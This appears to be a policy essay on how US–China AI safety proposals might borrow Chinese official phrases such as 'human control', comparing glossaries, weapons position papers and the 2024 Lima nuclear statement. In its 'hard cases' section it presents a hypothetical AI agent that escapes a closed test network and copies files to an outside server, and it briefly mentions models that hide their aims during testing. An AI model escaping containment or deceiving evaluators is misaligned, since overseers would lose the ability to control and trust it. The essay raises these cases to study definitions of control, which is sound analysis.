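# Drafting AI risk proposals in the vocabulary of Chinese official discourse

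## Why the wording of an AI risk proposal matters in Beijing

American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 to discuss the security risks of artificial intelligence. Their governments held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a new one. Western think tanks and research groups have written many proposals for such talks, usually in the vocabulary of Western AI research. These proposals often use the terms "alignment", which means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend, and "existential risk", which means a danger to humanity's survival. Some analysts and negotiators think Beijing would more readily accept the same proposals if they were written in terms the Chinese government already uses, such as "human control", "bottom line", "people-centered" and "AI for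 good".

A real proposal shows the difference. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, suggested five things the two governments might agree on. One of them comes down to this:

> The two governments declare that research on AI alignment and model control is an existentially important public good, and will share it publicly.

In Chinese official wording, the same request could run:

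> As two major AI powers, China and the United States will share research that keeps AI safe, reliable, controllable and always under human control, so that AI serves as an international public good.

The main phrases of the second version have official sources. "Safe, reliable, controllable" comes from the Action Plan on global AI governance that China issued in July 2025, as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. "Always under human control" comes from a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July 2026, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) quotes. The rewriting drops "alignment" and "existentially". It also moves the words "public good", which the American sentence applies to the research and the Action Plan applies to AI itself. The Action Plan also calls for spreading the technology to developing countries. A reader who noticed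 "public good" in both texts could mistake it for common ground.

Hardly anyone states the drafting advice as a rule, and it shows mainly in how people build their proposals. Siddiqui and colleagues, in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, started from what the two countries' own governance documents have in common and set aside subjects that were too sensitive. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) goes further by adapting a Western idea, the frontier safety policy, under which a company tests its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards to match. It fits this idea into the four phases of China's existing emergency management system, so a Chinese official can read the proposal as an extension of something the state already does.

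Jay Kimmel is a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. He asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people from AI safety and Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts who are in touch with their governments), to rate twelve possible topics. The second group was more hopeful about nearly all of them. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel concludes that the safety community must "hone its messages" for policymakers who have sat through years of quarrelsome dialogue. This is general advice about audience, and he does not recommend borrowing Beijing's phrases.

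The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) chose a different method for their own Track II dialogue. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams wrote parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each could see precisely what the other meant. At a session in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each gave its own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). This method let both teams keep their own vocabulary, but it produces no joint wording for two governments to sign.

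### How set phrases work

The case for Chinese wording depends on the role of set phrases (*tifa*, 提法), fixed wordings that the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party has approved and that officials repeat. This practice has no close equivalent in Western politics. When the wording changes, the policy has usually changed too. Qian Gang, in China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012), calls these phrases political signposts and treats the report to each Party congress, held every five years, as the Party's general lexicon.

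Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the Party creates a phrase. Debate over the wording takes place in internal channels that the public does not see. A drafting team works under instructions from the leadership, gathers comments, revises, and sends the text up for approval, typically to the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body. Choosing the words can be a separate step from choosing the policy. In 1986, a group working on political reform spent two days debating what to call its proposal after it had already settled the substance. It chose "building a socialist democracy", and the phrase went into the next congress report.

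Some phrases start below the top leadership. Xi announced the goal of a "world-class military" in 2016, but Wang thinks the phrase very likely grew out of air force research from a few years earlier, which used the term "world-class air force". Such phrases still rise through Chinese institutions and reach the public with a leader's authority behind them.

Once a phrase is approved, Party newspapers print and explain it, and officials show their loyalty by repeating it word for word, a practice called *biaotai* (表态, declaring one's position). From 2014, Xi pressed the Party to rank national security equally with economic growth, but for six years the collective documents and the press mostly did not adopt his wording. The leadership endorsed the phrase "integrated approach to development and security" in 2020. Wang counted 40 references to it in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and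 1,594 in 2021. A phrase's appearance in one speech, even the top leader's, is therefore weak evidence that it has settled.

Small departures from the approved words can bring a correction. In 1953 the Central Committee told Party and government bodies to stop saying "technology leans to one side" and say "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union" instead. In 2019 a department head at the Central Party School explained to a student why it was wrong to say that the Party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". One reason was that the Central Committee does not use that phrase, although two former general secretaries had used it.

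AI vocabulary spreads in similar ways. On 19 May 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together so that AI better serves "the progress of human civilization", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A nearly identical sentence appeared the following month in the introduction to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that the State Council (China's cabinet), the standards committee TC260 and prominent academics all echoed Xi's call for AI emergency preparedness.

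An official can safely repeat a set phrase because the leadership has already settled what it means and taken responsibility for it. A foreign term lacks that protection. Wang notes that slogans which do not come from the leaders can look like a challenge to their authority. He is writing about slogans inside China, but it is fair to infer that the same applies to a word like "alignment". An official who puts "alignment" into a draft has to explain to superiors whose goals the system should match, and Western usage will not settle the question. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes that the word can refer to one user's wishes or to the values of a whole society.

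Scholars are much less constrained by this caution. Qian sorts Chinese political language on a color scale: deep red for the language of the Mao era, light red for today's official vocabulary, light blue for words that the media may use but top leaders rarely do, and deep blue for forbidden terms. "Existential risk" is probably light blue. Xiao Qian, the CISS deputy director whose article on mutual distrust quotes Xi's speech, argued in April 2025 that the two countries should cooperate to "address the existential risks of AI". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo of similar Chinese statements collected by MIRI, an American research institute. A drafter who hears such language from a Chinese professor at a Track II meeting should not assume that a ministry can publish it.

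After a meeting, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, in its own words. Public remarks about the same talks can also differ. After the May 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, while Guo spoke of an "intergovernmental dialogue" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Wording that Beijing already uses has a better chance of appearing in both readouts. The case drafters most want to repeat is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

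### The texts behind the vocabulary

The AI phrases that a drafter might borrow come mostly from a handful of documents:

- 2017: the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the State Council's national strategy for AI.
- October 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for other governments, which uses both "people-centered" and "AI for good".
- July 2025: the Action Plan on global AI governance, whose listed principles include respect for sovereignty and 安全可控 ("secure and controllable").
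- September 2024 and September 2025: two versions of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body.

These do not carry equal weight. TC260 is a technical committee, and drafters can learn from its wording what Chinese specialists will recognize. But that wording does not bind the Foreign Ministry the way a phrase from Xi does.

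The official phrases also have fixed wording only in Chinese. Sinocism's translation of the Action Plan renders 可控 as "controllable" in one paragraph and "control" in the next, and 安全 as "safe" and then "security". So even if an English draft uses all the right-sounding words, a Chinese translator might not choose the official characters for them.

### Why some Chinese scholars distrust Western risk terms

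Part of the distrust concerns motives. Beijing accuses Washington of "containment", a policy of holding back China's rise, and Chinese writers have become quicker to see it in American AI policy since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses an article by two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who regard leadership in AI as a tool the United States uses to maintain its hegemony. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in Track II talks, reports that some Chinese observers believe Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is large. Someone who holds that view will read a proposal about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models as a request to slow down, whatever its author intended.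 Better wording will not remove a suspicion that rests on chip controls, but it can avoid adding to it.

Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, makes an argument about the wording itself in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an essay for the state newspaper China Daily. She begins by observing that scientists and officials from many countries agree at conference after conference that AI might threaten human survival, then go home and compete. She asks why, if the threat is truly existential, survival does not unite them.

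Her answer starts by contrasting AI with older dangers. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast yield and fallout, and climate change has indicators that scientists largely agree on. With AI, nobody can yet prove to everyone else whether the greatest risk is mass unemployment, discrimination by algorithms, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something no one has thought of, so each party can promote the definition that suits it. The American terms "existential risks" and "frontier models" (the most capable systems at any given time) draw attention to Silicon Valley's products. Anyone who accepts these terms also accepts that American firms are both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

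Dong says companies do the same on a smaller scale. When OpenAI talks about alignment with human goals, it points to a real technical problem and also to its own research strengths. Dong concludes that people now settle on a story about risk first and work out the technical threats afterwards, reversing the usual order. On this view, power lies in getting others to treat one's own definition as scientific consensus. Chinese officials have a related term, discourse power (话语权), for the ability to set the words in which others discuss an issue.

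A danger may be real even if the term for it benefits somebody. Dong acknowledges this, and she still wants solid technical research and contingency plans. Her picture of "the US" is too uniform, though. Xiao describes the Trump administration's AI documents of June 2026 as concerned with cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and military uses, which is the vocabulary of national security. "Existential risk" is used more by a community of researchers and some of the companies than by the current government in Washington. Still, the essay explains why a Chinese reader may share a worry but balk at the term for it, which is when a change of wording could help.

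Dong applies the same analysis to her own country. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which she describes as another strategic narrative, one that challenges Western dominance and calls for more multipolar governance. Europe's "trustworthy AI" is also a strategic narrative in her reading, and extends the EU's experience as a regulator of data. She does not look for a neutral vocabulary to replace them all, since she thinks a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary. Her analysis supports taking "existential risk" out of a proposal meant for Beijing, but it gives the drafter equal reason to ask whose interests the Chinese phrase serves before putting it in.

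## "Human control": what each side means by it

In Chinese official use, "human control" (人类控制) means that AI, including weapons that use it, must always stay under human direction. Chinese officials have written much less about how much direction is enough. The phrase looks like the easiest of the Chinese phrases to borrow, because Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed it in the Lima statement of November 2024 and it seems like something no government would oppose, but a drafter who borrows it also leaves open how much direction is enough.

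### From weapons to all AI

In December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented China's first position paper on regulating military AI, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) states that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries must try to make sure people can suspend them at any time. This makes control an obligation but the ability to suspend a weapon, which an outsider could at least test, only a goal. The ministry also wanted countries to treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility", so that nobody could blame the machine.

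China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) says that acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but "are always under human control". This time the Chinese government explained what it meant by control, which is that humans can suspend such a weapon at any time and that the weapon complies with the basic principles of the law of war, such as distinguishing fighters from civilians.

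A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs applied the phrase beyond weapons. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called on research and development bodies to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The duty now covers every kind of AI and falls on the people who build it. However, the Initiative omits the explanation from 2022 and doesn't specify whether an off switch would be enough.

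Chinese diplomats do not always use the phrase "human control". China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the same weapons convention as the 2022 paper, restates the country's approach to military AI using "people centered" and "AI for good" instead. But the wording of 2022 and 2023 matches what Xi said in Shanghai in July 2026. This repetition over four years, most recently by the top leader, is good evidence that it is a set phrase.

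### The five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon

The 2022 paper is the closest thing to an official Chinese account of what lies outside human control. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The unacceptable kind has five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
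- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task. The Chinese text has "full autonomy" (全自主性).
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon starts, nobody can stop it. The CISS glossary's English version calls this "irreversibility".
- **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, places and targets.
- **Evolution:** the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

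A 2018 Chinese paper, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, had already used the same five features to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. Under that definition, a weapon that lacked even one feature did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The 2022 version at least leaves such a weapon open to regulation.

The paper proposes a treaty, modeled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers, that would ban only weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The preceding paragraph introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which on its own might suggest that fewer would do. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, also reads the list as requiring all five in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He adds that China kept this threshold through the 2025 talks.

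It is hard to find a real weapon that would qualify. An old-fashioned antipersonnel mine has four of the five characteristics: it is lethal, it acts on its own once a soldier has laid it, nobody can call it off, and it kills whoever steps on it. It lacks the fifth, evolution, because it does not learn. (China would probably call a mine "automatic" rather than "autonomous", a distinction the paper recommends that diplomats draw.) The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for radar signals and dives onto the source, attacks only radars and does not evolve. The Phalanx, a gun that American warships use against incoming missiles, can pick and fire at targets by itself, but the crew can switch it off.

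Future weapons would fall outside the proposed ban nearly as easily. An army could build a small drone that targets human shapes, has no radio link and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. If the manufacturer froze its software before launch, the drone would not evolve, so the ban would not cover it. A weapon with all five characteristics would also be nearly useless to a commander, who could not aim it, stop it or predict what it would do, so China would lose very little by giving it up.

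Mako concludes that anything short of all five can be autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement, which goes a little further than the paper does. The human-hunting drone falls outside the ban, but it is not "acceptable" either, since nobody can suspend it and it cannot distinguish civilians. The paper has no rule for weapons between the two categories. The definition of acceptable weapons is therefore more useful to a foreign drafter than the list of five, because "can be suspended by human beings at any time" is a real standard and China wrote it. The standard's weakness is enforcement, since the paper leaves each country to choose its own measures.

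The UN talks differ from China's position largely in that one criterion is enough for a ban, whereas China requires all five of its characteristics. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN group of government experts on these weapons, covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. The Harpy would probably count, and so might the Phalanx in its automatic mode. The draft prohibits the use of a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering, or cannot comply with the law of war for some other reason. Two of China's five characteristics also appear in the draft as separate concerns: states should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, and that it can be deactivated in time or can disable itself.

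The Geneva talks have given drafters no definition of human control that both Washington and Beijing have accepted, and a treaty is unlikely to provide one soon. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN in October 2025 that it supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. The convention's review conference in November 2026 ended with a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is undecided. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) blames those two governments, not Beijing, for the outcome and describes the report that the expert group adopted in September as heavily watered down.

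### Two glossaries side by side

The nearest substitute is the pair of glossaries from the Brookings–CISS Track II dialogue. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and the experts agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. The glossaries had a precedent. Xiao Qian recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the five recognized nuclear powers published a common glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

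The Brookings and Chinese teams each published a first AI glossary on 30 August 2024. According to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the dialogue had held 14 meetings by June 2026 and each side had issued three sets of terms. The glossaries are unofficial, and Brookings states that its definitions carry no authority. But the Chinese working group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so its entries are a fair guide to how well-placed Chinese specialists use the words.

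The table condenses three entries from Brookings (2024), Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and CISS's sequel, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the action is lawful, and have trained on a properly tested weapon | A scholars' term, not an official military one. A human confirms at key points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
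| Controllability (可控性) | People can understand, regulate and manage how the system decides and what it produces | Another name for human control. People can direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what the system does |
| Loss of control (失控) | People cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not operate according to the goals humans intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

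Campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but it is a poor choice for a US–China text because neither government has adopted it. The Brookings team took its definition of the phrase from a primer by the American scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Mako writes that China insists on meaningful human control, but the Chinese papers of 2021 and 2022 use "human control" with no adjective before it.

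The adjective "meaningful" also translates badly. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), the Chinese original of the first glossary, uses 有目的的人类控制, which translates back into English as "purposeful human control". English speakers use "meaningful" to rule out control that exists only on paper. "Purposeful" doesn't rule that out, because a person can press a button on purpose without knowing what it will do.

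Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said at the Brookings event that discussing this term let the two teams map how each country's technological traditions and security culture shape its understanding of AI. The two sides use the same English word, "controllability", but define it differently. The American entry begins with understanding the system, while the Chinese entry is about being able to act on it and covers understanding under a separate heading, "explainability". The closest American match for the Chinese entry is "governability", which Brookings explains partly as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Translating an American's "controllable" as 可控 therefore probably loses the part about understanding.

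### Loss of control has no settled Chinese definition

Chinese officials warn about loss of control (失控), but Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term, according to a December 2025 CISS entry by Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law. He observes that Chinese writers usually define control and treat whatever falls short of it as loss of control. His own definition draws on a scenario in the TC260 framework in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power.

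Under Li's definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The "or" makes this much broader than the American entry. Brookings mentions misalignment as one possible *cause* of losing control. For Li, a system that pursues the wrong goal is already out of control, even if an engineer is watching it and can shut it off. Read literally, his definition would cover a customer service chatbot that keeps offering refunds its owner never approved.

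Li also lists two narrower uses from other Chinese documents, one of which could derail a negotiation. It refers to "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might extract from an AI model. Because the model in this scenario does exactly what its user asks, Western safety researchers would call this misuse and distinguish it from an AI system acting against its operators. If an American delegation proposes talks on "loss of control" to discuss such systems, the Chinese side could arrive with ideas about keeping weapons knowledge from extremists, which is also a correct reading of the agenda.

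Li borrows two tests from international law to give the idea of control some legal structure. Courts developed them to decide when an armed group counts as acting for a state. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. The International Court of Justice applied the stricter test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred the looser one in 1999. Li suggests applying both tests by analogy, with "AI system" in place of "armed group".

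The analogy is useful because it separates general direction of a system from command over each of its actions. A company that trains an AI agent, gives it computers and plans its work has overall control of it, but may not have ordered any of its individual actions. Li does not choose between the two tests, though the choice greatly affects how much the owner is responsible for. Under effective control, the owner is responsible for less as the agent decides more for itself. Under overall control, the owner stays responsible, which fits China's principle that humans are the final subject of responsibility.

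The analogy is limited because both tests determine who is responsible for an act, usually after the damage is done. They don't determine whether the system could have been stopped, which is what most people worried about loss of control want to know. A court can also try the commanders of a militia that exceeds its orders, but an AI system has no commanders of its own.

### Why human control is not alignment

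A drafter who replaces "alignment" with "human control" changes the request as well as the tone. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, while human control concerns whether people can direct and stop it. The two often go together, but a system can have one without the other.

Software that balances a national power grid exactly as its operators wish is aligned. But if they have relied on it for so long that nobody could run the grid without it, they could not stop it at short notice without blacking out the country, so their control is mostly nominal. Conversely, a model that has picked up bad aims in training is under control for as long as its developers keep it isolated, check its work and can shut it down. Human control can also mean perfect obedience to a person with bad aims. A surveillance system that tracks dissidents on command satisfies every part of the CISS entry on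 controllability except the clause about ethical and legal standards, and the government sets the legal standards.

The Center for American Progress, for example, asked the two governments to share research on both alignment and model control. If a rewritten version kept only the term "human control", a laboratory could fulfill its side with better monitoring and a reliable off switch, and share nothing about how to give a model the right goals.

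Chinese vocabulary does have terms that could express alignment. "Value alignment" (价值对齐) exists as a technical term, and the TC260 framework, as Li quotes it, lists it among the things that principles for trustworthy AI should cover. The word "reliable" (可靠) may be more useful. The CISS glossary defines a reliable system as one that operates consistently with its preset goals under various conditions, including attack, which is close to alignment. "Reliable" already appears beside "controllable" in the official formula "safe, reliable, controllable", so a drafter could keep the formula and define "reliable" in a separate clause. However, the CISS entry does not cover a model that behaves well under testing while hiding other aims, the possibility that most worries many alignment researchers.

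The verb "align" in an English translation is weak evidence that a Chinese text is about the goals inside a model. The 2023 Initiative asks countries to "align AI development with humanity's common values", but that sentence is about what countries and companies choose to develop.

### When "controllable" means "made in China"

The adjective 可控 ("controllable") causes a different problem because its meaning varies with context. In phrases about weapons or the behavior of models, it means that people can steer the system. In industrial policy, it often appears as 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", which means that China can make and maintain a technology that foreigners cannot cut off. When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build 自主可控 hardware and software for AI, he was talking about chips and basic software.

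A system can meet one meaning of control without meeting the other. An unsupervised drone could be fully 自主可控 if it were made in China, while a model running on American chips would not be, however carefully people supervised it. The word 自主 adds to the confusion because it can mean a country's independence from suppliers or a machine's independence from people, as in the ordinary Chinese term for "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). A careless translator could therefore render a policy of buying Chinese chips as a demand for autonomous yet controllable machines.

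The meaning of "controllable" usually depends on the subject of the sentence. If the subject is chips, supply chains or "core technologies", the word refers to self-reliance. When China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in a statement on military AI that the technology must remain "secure, reliable, and controllable", the subject was risk, and "controllable" meant steerable. The shorter 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), which is in the 2025 Action Plan, is harder to interpret. In 2015 American business groups fought Chinese banking rules that demanded "secure and controllable" technology because they expected the rules to shut out foreign suppliers, and US Commerce Department officials may still remember that dispute.

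The official English version of the 2022 weapons paper renders 安全、可靠、可控 as "secure, reliable, manageable", so anyone who searches the English documents for "controllable" will miss it. The safest course is to write 人类控制 for human control and to use 可控 only in the fixed formula.

### Three hard cases

Is a human in control when an AI system recommends targets and an officer has twenty seconds to accept or reject each one? At that pace, the officer can approve up to 180 targets an hour.

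Under the Chinese papers of 2021 and 2022, an officer's confirmation of a strike would probably count as human control, provided that someone can suspend the system and it obeys the law of war. The CISS entry on meaningful human control supports the same reading, because the officer confirms before the strike and the entry sets no minimum for time or information. The CISS glossary leaves the officer even less to do under "target confirmation", where the AI system checks whether the target is lawful. The UN experts' draft, by contrast, calls for a human to assess the legal obligations and for states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

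By the Brookings entry, a twenty-second approval probably does not count as human control, because twenty seconds is rarely enough for an informed decision about whether an attack is lawful. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be read either to allow such an approval or to rule it out, so the American position is not simply stricter than the Chinese one. A text that says only "human control" would let both armed forces continue such approvals. If the drafter wants to slow them down, the text has to mention time, information or the right to refuse.

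Developers can turn off most of today's large AI models but cannot fully explain why they produce a given answer. Under the CISS definition, such a system can be controllable even if it does badly on explainability. Under the Brookings definition, it is not fully controllable, though it may be governable. Under the 2023 Initiative, developers should "improve" explainability but "ensure" human control, which is the same order of priority as CISS's.

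Campaigners for a treaty reject that separation. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the UN experts deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The December 2025 version requires only that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. Regardless of who wanted the change, it brings the international draft closer to the Chinese definition on this point.

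The campaigners have the better argument, because an off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. A person who cannot tell normal behavior from the start of a failure will often press it too late. But readers in Beijing will probably not take "human control" to include any requirement to understand the system. A drafter who wants that requirement should state it in a separate sentence, and can use the official term "explainability" (可解释性).

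A company tests a civilian AI agent on a programming task inside a closed network. The agent finds a way out, copies some files to an outside server and keeps working on its task. An hour later an engineer notices and shuts it down.

The Chinese papers of 2021 and 2022 do not apply, since no weapon is involved. The 2023 Initiative does apply, and the company has broken it if "always" is read literally. The glossaries differ on when control was lost. Under the CISS definition, it was lost as soon as the agent did something its developers had not intended, even if they could have stopped it at any moment. Under the Brookings definition, it depends on whether people were unable to oversee the agent during that hour or simply were not looking, and the company will certainly prefer the second account. A third definition, which CISS quotes from a Chinese white paper on AI agents, covers an agent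 that leaves its preset course with "unpredictable physical consequences", which may not include copied files.

Li's two legal tests also produce different results here. The company had overall control of the agent because it built it, equipped it and set its task, but it lacked effective control because nobody ordered the escape. Two governments could therefore promise in good faith to notify each other of every "loss of control" and still disagree about whether this incident required notification. An agreement that specified the event, such as an AI system running on computers its operators did not authorize, would leave less room for disagreement.

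## The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

At their meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House readout. They signed no document, so the statement consists of one sentence in the American readout and part of a sentence in the Chinese one.

People who advise drafting proposals in China's official vocabulary favor the November 2024 statement as an example because it uses "human control", an official Chinese phrase, and because Beijing had avoided similar pledges for the previous year. But one of the pledges Beijing avoided also used the phrase "human control".

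### From the US pledge to Lima

The United States, Britain and France first made the pledge in August 2022, when they told a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and later pledges. That October, the Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out US nuclear policy, but referred to a human "in the loop". The Pentagon had used that phrase since 2012 for weapons that cannot attack a target until an operator has selected and authorized it. A human "on the loop" can only stop a system that would otherwise act by itself.

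Washington then tried to persuade other countries to say the same. In February 2023 it included the nuclear pledge in a political declaration on military AI, but removed it from the November version. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained that the subject needed much more discussion and that the United States did not want the pledge to become a "stumbling block". Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* takes her explanation as a sign that China was not the only country with doubts.

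Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, that same month. Before the meeting, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the two leaders would pledge not to let AI control nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and did not set up formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Lawfare suggests that Beijing may have put little value on the American offer because Washington had already bound itself and would give up nothing new. It also mentions "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

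The State Department tried again in public on 2 May 2024, when its official Paul Dean said that the United States would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Geneva dialogue later that month a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. That department manages relations with Washington, and the ministry has a separate one for arms control.

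Nearly 100 countries attended a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea in September 2024. About 60 of them, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that kept the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons almost unchanged. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign the blueprint, although it was not legally binding. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to reserve nuclear decisions for humans.

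China agreed two months later in Lima. Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. When a reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, Sullivan did not answer directly. He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

### What "the decision" leaves out

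The Lima sentence is shorter than the earlier texts because it covers less.

| Text | What humans must have | Where they must have it |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop'" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
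| Lima statement, November 2024 | "human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

A decision to launch comes in the middle of a long process. Sensors pick up something that may be a missile. Officers and software judge whether it is real, and staff list possible responses with targets for each. Someone briefs the leader, who decides. The crews then receive the order, check that it is genuine, and fire. The Lima text covers only the decision, whereas "informing" in the Seoul text covers the steps before it and "executing" covers the steps after it.

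Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, group the existing and possible uses of AI in nuclear command into three areas. All of them fall outside the Lima wording as long as a person makes the final choice:

- **Strategic warning:** AI sorts data from satellites, radar and intelligence to detect an attack. It can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is.
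- **Targeting:** AI helps to find and track targets, such as mobile missile launchers, and to guide weapons to them.
- **Decision support:** AI collects and analyzes data, passes it along the chain of command and recommends actions. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which large language models showed a potential to contribute to escalation.

The best-known false alarm shows why the early steps matter. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system called Oko reported an American missile attack when there was none. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it to be a malfunction. The Seoul text would require a human in Petrov's job, because his report would have informed any decision to retaliate. Under the Lima text, the Soviet Union could have replaced him with software. The Soviet leader would still have decided whether to retaliate, but with only a few minutes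 to decide and an automated report that missiles were on the way.

The steps after the decision are harder to judge. Suppose a leader signs an order in peacetime telling a computer to launch a retaliatory strike if it detects nuclear explosions at home and loses contact with headquarters. A government lawyer could argue that a human made the decision years in advance and that the Lima wording does not require a second decision. That argument is much harder to make under the Seoul text, which also requires humans to take part in executing the decision. The Lima wording also does not mention stopping a nuclear war once it has begun, which the 2022 US review covered.

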